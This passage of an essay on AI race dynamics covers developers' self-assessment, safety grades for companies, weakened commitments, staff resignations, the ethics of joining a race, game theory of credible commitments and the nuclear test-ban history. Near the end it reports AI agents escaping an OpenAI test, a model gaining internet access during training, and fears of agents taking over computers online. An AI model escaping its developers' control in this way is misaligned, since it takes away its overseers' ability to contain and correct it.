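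Even people with strong evidence to the contrary consider themselves better than others. In *Behind Bars but Above the Bar* (2014), Sedikides and colleagues asked 79 prisoners in England to compare themselves with the average member of the public. The prisoners rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy. Obeying the law was the only trait on which they rated themselves as equal rather than better.

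In an experiment reported in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), 83% of a group of students predicted, weeks before a charity sale of daffodils, that they would buy at least one flower. The group expected only 56% of their fellow students to do so, and 43% did. Their predictions about each other were roughly right, but they greatly overestimated themselves, apparently because they thought about their own good intentions but about other people's likely behaviour. If AI developers make the same mistake, they may be fairly realistic about a rival's risk, R1, and much too hopeful about their own, U1.

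A chief executive has more at stake than a student buying flowers, and compares the company with rivals he or she knows well. People flatter themselves less when they compare themselves with a particular person than with a vague average. But executives' money and reputations depend on the answer, and their colleagues joined because they already believed in the company. A given company may still be right about itself, but an outsider learns very little from its claim to be the more responsible party if nearly everyone makes that claim whether or not it is true.

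### What an outside comparison found

The best-known outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models described earlier. The experts graded against fixed standards, so every company could have earned an A (4 points).

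| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

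The last column covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, including plans for keeping it under control.

Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, which gives its staff some outside support for their opinion of it. But its lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, slightly more than the step from a C to a C+, and both companies got the same poor grade in existential safety. In the earlier example, a party with an even chance of winning had to be 12 percentage points safer than its rival to make up for the haste it added. Nobody knows how to turn grades into percentages, but a difference this small is weak support for either company racing the other.

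Anthropic scores about two whole grades above xAI and DeepSeek, so the argument is much stronger if one of them would otherwise win. But in 2026 the three companies with the best grades also had the strongest models, so each one's most likely rival was one of the other two. The grades therefore give all three a better reason to stay ahead of the rest than to race each other. Even a large gap helps only if the safer company is safe enough while racing, and the reviewers called the leading companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

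The index has weaknesses. It depends mostly on what companies publish, which the institute could not verify. xAI had answered the institute's questionnaire before but did not this time, so its fall may be partly due to missing answers rather than worse practice. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a difference of 0.38 points is larger than the disagreement among reviewers.

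### How much drift the argument can stand

Of the eight companies that the institute graded both times, four got worse within about six months and one improved. Even a small chance of such a decline can make joining the race more dangerous than staying out. In the earlier example, joining with a 0.6 chance of finishing first lowered the total risk from 20% to 18.8%. But if there is more than a one in six chance that we become as careless as the rival before the race ends, raising our risk from 14% to 26%, joining increases the total risk. A 6% chance of decline each year adds up to more than one in six within three years.

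OpenAI has the longest record of change. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, its non-profit board kept control. In November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal right to replace him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

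In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control, then gave up that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When it finished reorganising in October 2025, it removed the limit on investors' profits. The non-profit kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors, while Microsoft had about 27%. OpenAI argues that it needs ordinary shares to raise the huge sums its work requires, and that the non-profit now has far more money for charity. Both points are true, but they also show how a company can move away from its original structure through a series of decisions that each make sense when it has rivals to keep up with.

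A company can become less cautious when its more cautious people leave. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power at the time to a team working on controlling superintelligence. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careless

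Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

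Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fuller reason. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

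- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, for as long as its lead lasts.
- If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will do at least as well as they do, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor finds a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

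The list leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the situation people usually have in mind when they say "better us than them". Anthropic has not promised to stop in that case, though under a later version of the policy it "would strongly consider" a pause in cases outside the list. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' prediction that a reckless opponent makes a careful one less careful, so the advantage that justifies joining the race is least certain when the race is closest.

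Anthropic's defenders can reply that keeping the old promise could leave the public worse off if a pause by one company would not slow the others, and that withdrawing a promise is more honest than breaking it in an emergency. The index's reviewers were unpersuaded and complained of a "moving goalpost". They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. OpenAI had made an exception for rivals before Anthropic did, reserving the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

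One threshold in the new policy is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

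Anthropic gave up sales while its rivals were close behind, which is the best evidence against the view that competition always erodes a company's caution. But the sacrifice was limited, because a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them for its own research. In the same month, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who can change the company's mind

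Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public raised the question of whether investors could change its direction. The share structure in its October 2026 filing gives them little power to do so. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single share, held through a company that the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote that share, its vote follows the public's votes. They lose the controlling vote once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, elects a majority of the board.

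The structure guards against impatient shareholders, but it can't stop the founders from changing their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The fifth premise then depends heavily on seven people's prediction of their own behavior, the kind of prediction that Epley and Dunning's students got wrong.

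Voting rights also don't remove the need for money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the quarterly rate of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. A company with bills this large can afford a short pause much more easily than a long one.

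### The resignations of 2026

Several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The resignation that drew the most attention came in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the first and largest stage of training models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins 2026). He accused both of "gambling with our lives".

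Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about what to do, and he stayed at the company. His frankness counts in Anthropic's favour, since many employers would not tolerate it. But his reply also means that the company the index rated most careful was racing towards superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe.

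David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear power stations require. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). It could also point out that it had just paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after one gained limited access to the internet.

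People who resign in public are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and neither are those who stay, many of whom own valuable shares. Robinson's essay mentions that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Whichever side is right, a forecast of how such a company will behave in five years is mostly about people who haven't joined it yet.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people follow his advice, the companies will lose the staff who made them more careful, and the fifth premise will become less true of all of them. If those staff stay, they may prevent some mistakes, but their presence also helps each company argue that it is the responsible one.

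### George and the keener chemist

Even if the premise is true and stays true, it doesn't follow that a person who thinks the work is wrong ought to do it. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) raised this problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, with an example that could have come from the weapons programmes described above.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague made the offer partly out of worry about this man.

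Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results. They would say George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons come more slowly. Williams objects that this ignores whose act it is. He thinks each person is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". If George has to abandon his deepest convictions whenever that would best limit the damage from other people's plans, then other people decide how he lives. In a race, the most reckless competitor would decide what all the conscientious ones must work on.

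George has unusually strong reasons to take the job. There is only one post, his rival is certain to fill it if he declines, and he can keep the rival out by accepting and then working slowly. An AI founder who starts a new company doesn't displace the rival, and can't work slowly if the company is to keep up with the leaders. A safety researcher who keeps a job at an existing company so that someone less careful won't get it is in a position much closer to George's.

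Williams shows that better expected consequences don't by themselves oblige anyone to take part, but he doesn't show that taking part is always wrong. In his companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thinks Jim probably should. A potential victim of the keener chemist's weapons could fairly say that their life matters more than George's integrity, and an AI catastrophe could kill far more than 20 people. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while someone joining an AI race is guessing about all five premises.

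### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a similar scientist in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He is less sympathetic to refusal than Williams is, and suspects that people who care most about not doing evil themselves are being possessive about their own virtue. But he also argues against one of the most common excuses for taking part, that a single person's contribution is too small to matter.

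Glover imagines a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits, feeling guilty, each take one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that someone whose act has too small an effect to notice is still responsible for a share of the harm that all such acts do together. If 1,000 recruits together brought a dangerous AI system forward by 100 days, each would be responsible for about two and a half hours of that speedup.

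The bandits' excuse differs from the older colleague's point that someone else would take the job. If another person really would do exactly the same thing, taking the job adds no harm to divide. In that case Glover, who judges acts mainly by their results, looks for side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not delay the bomb, but it showed that a scientist could leave.

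The best reply to Glover is that people can divide benefits in the same way as harms. An engineer who joins the most careful company is responsible for a share of whatever safety it brings and of the haste. His principle therefore doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but it does rule out counting only one of them. A founder can't count the company's good influence on the industry and then dismiss the speed it adds as too small to notice.

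The claim that someone else would do the work can also fail when people act together. A company can quickly replace one engineer who resigns, and the engineer may reasonably feel that leaving achieved nothing. The company would struggle to replace several hundred experienced researchers at once, so Bengio's advice makes more sense for a large group than for any one of its members.

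## What makes a promise between rivals believable

Researchers who plan to resign together each need to know that the others will resign too. Rivals who want to slow down together have the same problem, but each has to keep believing, perhaps for years, that the other isn't racing in secret.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because they would notice if it were broken, or because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. A rival's commitment weakens the case for racing only if it makes us doubt one of the first three premises. If the rival opens its laboratories, we may learn that it can't build the technology soon. If it binds itself to stop for as long as we do, we have less reason to think that it would go on without us. If the winner has to share its gains, being first is less of an advantage. Even a sincere promise to use the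 technology only for good purposes doesn't weaken the argument, because it gives no sign that the rival will build the technology any later.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two rivals play an assurance game in which each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

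Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice if p is more than two thirds. So even a side that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will race if it thinks the other has a 60% chance of holding back.

Early detection lowers this threshold. If the cheated side notices in time to recover some ground, it might get 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + (1 − p), which is at least as good as racing if p is at least one half. The side that was 60% confident in its rival now does better by stopping, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

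If racing alone pays 5, however, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Early detection doesn't help, because restraint is then worth 1 + 3p, always one unit too little. In a single round, only a change in the prize can make restraint pay. Suppose that the rivals arrange beforehand for a lone racer to hand over 2 of its 5 units:

| Case | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Trust needed for restraint |
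|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 3 | 0 | At least two thirds |
| With early detection | 3 | 1 | At least one half |
| Larger prize | 5 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Larger prize, early detection | 5 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Larger prize, 2 units shared | 3 | 2 | None |

In the last case, a side that holds back never does worse than one that races.

Repeated rounds can have a similar effect. If a rival would respond to cheating by racing in every later round, a cheater gains one unit once, by getting 5 instead of 4, and then loses two units in each round that follows. Cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least one third. But someone who believes that the first superintelligence will settle everything expects no rounds after the decisive one, so the threat of later losses would not deter them from cheating in it.

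### Observable promises

The economist Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a company's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both want the deal, but they may find no way to make the promise binding.

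Other people often can't observe whether someone has kept a promise. Schelling's remedy is to bargain over something the parties can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. An employer who can't measure a salesman's effort pays him a commission on sales. Rivals who can't measure each other's progress could limit something they can count, such as factories or test explosions. What they count has to be closely tied to progress, or a rival can respect the limit and race anyway.

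How quickly the parties need to detect cheating depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a leader that is eight months ahead stops, while its rival secretly continues at full speed. If the leader finds out after three months and needs two more to restart its own work, it still has a three-month lead. It loses its lead only if detection and restarting together take eight months. Inspectors can therefore miss a violation for some time without putting the leader in danger.

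This calculation assumes that the rival advances no faster than the leader did. If it can copy the leader's work and move twice as fast, it closes six months of the gap in three. The party behind has even less protection, because if the leader cheats, three months of secret work widen the gap from eight months to eleven. Two rivals who are level have no lead to protect them, so each needs faster detection than a clear leader would. An inspection system that satisfies the leader may therefore leave the other side with good reason to refuse the deal.

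### Promises that are costly to break

Schelling also considers a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The man makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller then has to believe he won't pay more, because a higher price plus the forfeit would exceed $20,000. A rival could similarly commit to restraint by agreeing to a large penalty for racing. But Schelling notes that the third person may agree to cancel the bet. A penalty restrains a government or a company only if whoever collects it can't be persuaded to waive it.

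Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later if they break their word, for example because voters would punish them. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops.

Sinking costs is less useful than tying hands for promising restraint. A government that spends a fortune on monitoring stations shows that it takes an agreement seriously, but the money is gone whether or not it cheats later, so it is just as tempted to cheat. Tying hands reduces that temptation. This matters because, according to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat is a burden to carry out when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden to keep when it succeeds. By then, the other side has already stopped racing, and the party that made the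 promise has what it wanted.

### Conditional promises and small first steps

An unconditional promise to stop gives a rival no reason to stop too, and may leave the careful side far behind. A conditional promise, to hold back as long as the rival does and race if it races, is also a threat. It bears most directly on the third premise, because a rival that believes the promise knows that its own choice will decide ours. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was unconditional.

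Conditional promises have two drawbacks. A side that can't tell an accident from a violation may resume racing over a false alarm. And two rivals who each say "we will stop if you stop" can both wait forever for the other to stop first.

The psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way for one rival to begin reducing tension, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that one side takes a friendly step small enough to reverse safely but large enough to show that something has changed. If the other side answers with a comparable step, the first takes a bigger one. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of a talk to a Harvard student group, a suitable step had to be peaceful in itself and offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". One example was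 withdrawing from some foreign bases.

Schelling gives the example of two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second may be tempted to keep the money. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a continuing reason to be honest. Rivals could pause in the same way, a month at a time. This works less well if a single breakthrough can decide the race, because a rival can then get most of the prize by cheating once.

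Small steps also can't make a government want an agreement. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011) examines talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly agreed on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May 1955. Declassified papers suggest that the American government did not want an agreement at the time, so Soviet concessions could not produce one. Unilateral steps also leave doubt about their military effect. Carnegie Endowment (2000) recommends that both sides follow a common standard, such as storing warheads away from the areas where forces are deployed, and allow each other to visit and see what has changed.

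### Making second place bearable

The second premise is much weaker if the loser shares in the winner's success. Schelling mentions that competing firms may exchange shares, which gives each an interest in the other's profits. Rivals could also build the technology together, or trade a concession on one subject for one on another.

A promise to share is hard to believe because the winner has to keep it after the race, when the loser is least able to enforce it. A party that has just broken a promise not to race is also unlikely to keep a second one. The rivals therefore have to set up the arrangement before anyone wins, while each still has something to withhold.

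Rivals also have to decide what to share. Sharing the technology itself adds to the risk of accidents. It is safer to share the money or medicines it produces, but that does little to reassure a country that mainly fears the winner will tell it what to do.

Rivals can also make the prize less valuable. Schelling observes that if two countries want to keep an island out of military use, they may have to make it useless. The Outer Space Treaty did something similar by law when it barred the winner of the Moon race from claiming territory there.

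### The moratorium that failed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear weapons tests from November 1958 until September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces how the moratorium collapsed.

The Soviet Union made the first offer to stop nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and shortly before an American series was due to begin. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American tests and had scientists add more, because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards. When he did, the promise to stop on a future date set off a short race, as both sides hurried to test before the pause started. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more in the first three days of November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook.

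The moratorium consisted of separate public statements with various conditions, rather than a treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. Diplomats in Geneva were meanwhile trying to negotiate a permanent ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and 10 on ships, and American officials were fairly confident that it would detect cheating.

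That confidence weakened in January 1959, when Eisenhower's science adviser told him that underground explosions were hard to detect below about 20 kilotons, not 5 as scientists had believed. A country might therefore hide a test as large as the Hiroshima explosion. In the game above, this is like lowering the payoff for holding back alone, so each side needs more trust in the other to hold back. American negotiators wanted more inspections on Soviet territory to make up for the weaker detection, but Soviet leaders would accept no more than three a year.

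A promise can fail because the other side can't confirm that it is being kept, even when everyone is keeping it. Nobody had shown that the Soviet Union was cheating on the nuclear test moratorium. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that it probably wasn't, because getting caught would do it too much political damage. But in May Robert Komer, a White House official, argued that the main military reason to resume testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. McDonnell concludes that this fear eroded American support for the moratorium.

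The penalty for leaving the testing moratorium was also small. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. Soviet leaders said they would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined, began testing in February 1960, and in May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to test as well. Apart from a rival's tests, the main consequence of ending the moratorium was bad publicity, and each government tried to make sure the other was blamed. After meeting Khrushchev in Vienna that June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

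On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. More inspectors might have calmed American fears, but they could not have stopped a government willing to break its word in public. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September, but it had prepared the series so hastily that its scientists learned little. This shows why an estimate of a country's lead should include the time it would need to restart testing.

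The Soviet decision is fair evidence that a rival will leave an arrangement once it expects to gain by leaving. People who doubt that rivals can restrain themselves may see it as proof, but the Soviet Union had held back for almost three years, and by the summer of 1961 both governments were looking for a way to leave the arrangement.

### The test ban that held

In *American University Commencement* (1963), delivered on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He added that this declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty. The pledge was close to what Osgood had recommended, and the Belfer Center reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Other countries could see whether the United States was keeping its word, and Kennedy could reverse the decision if they tested. He also gave up little at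 first, since the country had completed a series of atmospheric tests the year before.

The Soviet government newspaper Izvestia printed Kennedy's whole speech, according to Murrow's *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*. Khrushchev still refused inspections on Soviet soil, but on 2 July he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet Union had turned down similar proposals in 1959, 1961 and 1962 (Bechhoefer, 1973, *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*). Negotiators met on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. The next day Khrushchev told the American envoy that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt (U.S. Department of State, *Editorial Note*).

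The Belfer Center credits the halt with leading directly to the treaty, but other events also made a treaty more likely. Before Kennedy spoke, the three governments had already agreed to hold the talks, and in April Soviet officials had agreed to discuss a direct line between the two capitals. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders only months earlier. The halt probably made agreement easier and quicker, but nobody can say that the treaty depended on it.

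The treaty succeeded where the earlier talks had failed because it still allowed underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to check. The United States had lowered its demand to a minimum of seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union had stayed at three. Kennedy said in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the treaty banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police". It needed no inspectors, monitoring posts or international body, because instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect the forbidden explosions.

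Even the definition of an underground test depended on something observable. Bechhoefer explains that simply exempting underground tests would have let a country cover a bomb with a shovelful of dirt and call the test underground. The treaty therefore forbids any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets it off.

Leaving underground tests out also reduced the temptation to cheat. Kennedy admitted that a test millions of miles away in space might go unnoticed, but argued that a country could learn the same things more easily, and legally, by testing underground. A cheat would have gained little and risked losing the whole treaty. Any party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but only with three months' notice. The Soviet Union had given two days' notice in 1961. Kennedy also promised to stay ready to resume testing,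 so that a Soviet breach would not catch the United States unprepared again.

Over the following months, each side also announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Russia Matters describes these as unilateral steps that the two governments had not negotiated in detail.

To get a test ban that both sides could believe, the superpowers accepted the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which let them keep developing weapons underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty therefore did little to restrain them, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. It also greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the benefit governments most agreed on. The Biological Weapons Convention promised far more but gave nobody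 a way to check compliance.

France and China never signed the test ban, and both tested in the atmosphere after 1963. The Soviet Union had used French tests as an excuse to leave the moratorium in 1961, but the three original parties to the treaty kept to it anyway. Kennedy had said the United States could safely do so because no other country's tests could offset the ability of American forces to survive an attack and strike back. An agreement can survive a few outsiders, provided they are too far behind to threaten the countries that have stopped.

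## What AI companies have promised each other

AI companies have nothing like the test ban treaty. They have made their promises in a charter, in essays, on social media and in one accord with the White House, and a rival could probably not sue a company for breaking any of them. Four questions help to judge how much such a promise should reassure a rival:

- Can outsiders see whether the company is keeping it?
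- What would the company lose by breaking it?
- Does it depend on what rivals do?
- Would it still bind the company under different owners?

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains probably the most far-reaching of these promises. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would settle the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

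In the clause, OpenAI concedes that one of "them" might be good enough. A careful rival that believed OpenAI's promise would have no reason to rush the last two years of development, when haste is likely to be most dangerous, because OpenAI would be helping it by then.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. Musk called Anthropic the leader in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it the best grade for safety, so an outsider could argue that the clause is close to applying. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is no more careful than OpenAI, or that Anthropic's chance of success within two years is below one half, and nobody could prove OpenAI wrong. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause, and it still competes with Anthropic for customers, researchers and money.

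The charter is a statement of principles, not a contract. After the 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI's non-profit still appoints the company's directors, who could in theory insist on the clause. But they would have to tell investors that the company was about to give its work to a competitor, and the events of November 2023 suggest that it is hard for a board to impose an unpopular decision on OpenAI.

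### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the statement, 1,324 people had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

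Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to word it. But signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down. According to the statement, "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. The AI Daily Brief lists the objections that followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

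John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing. He thought the statement helped create common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. That matters in an assurance game, where a company may doubt that its rivals want to hold back. If their chief scientists sign the same request, it has some evidence that they do. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

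Amodei proposed a plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

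Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, but he believed an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had alarmed him, and he feared a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

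Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within hours (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026). According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

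Sacks had a point, because a company can endorse a joint slowdown without giving anything up. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would support one as sincerely as companies in an assurance game. The two kinds of company behave differently only when a rival has stopped and they have a chance to pull ahead. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence for or against the third premise, that a rival would go on if we held back.

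### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already given its rivals one such chance and soon gave them another. Altman said that the July break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for what it does (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). At the Black Hat security conference that month, OpenAI used the phrase "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" in its account of the break-in, according to a press report quoted in MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026).

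OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Since then it has trained them without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI lost time by pausing, but it is hard to say how much that time mattered. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI was three months ahead of a rival, a complete stop of 11 days would have used up about an eighth of its lead. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though a company can also have commercial reasons for delaying a share sale.

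No rival is publicly known to have paused because OpenAI had. This is only weak evidence for the third premise, because OpenAI stopped to repair faults in its own security and did not present the pauses as an offer to its rivals. The rivals may have seen no reason to join, or may have learned of a pause too late. Outsiders also could not easily check that OpenAI had stopped.

### Evaluators inside the companies

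Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and keeps its promises. They would also report incidents and help assess both the company's finished products and how it trains its models.

Evaluators' access during training matters because a company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. Evaluators who test models only at release would miss months of secret progress, during which a company breaking a promise of restraint could build a lead. Access during training could therefore make such promises between companies easier to believe.

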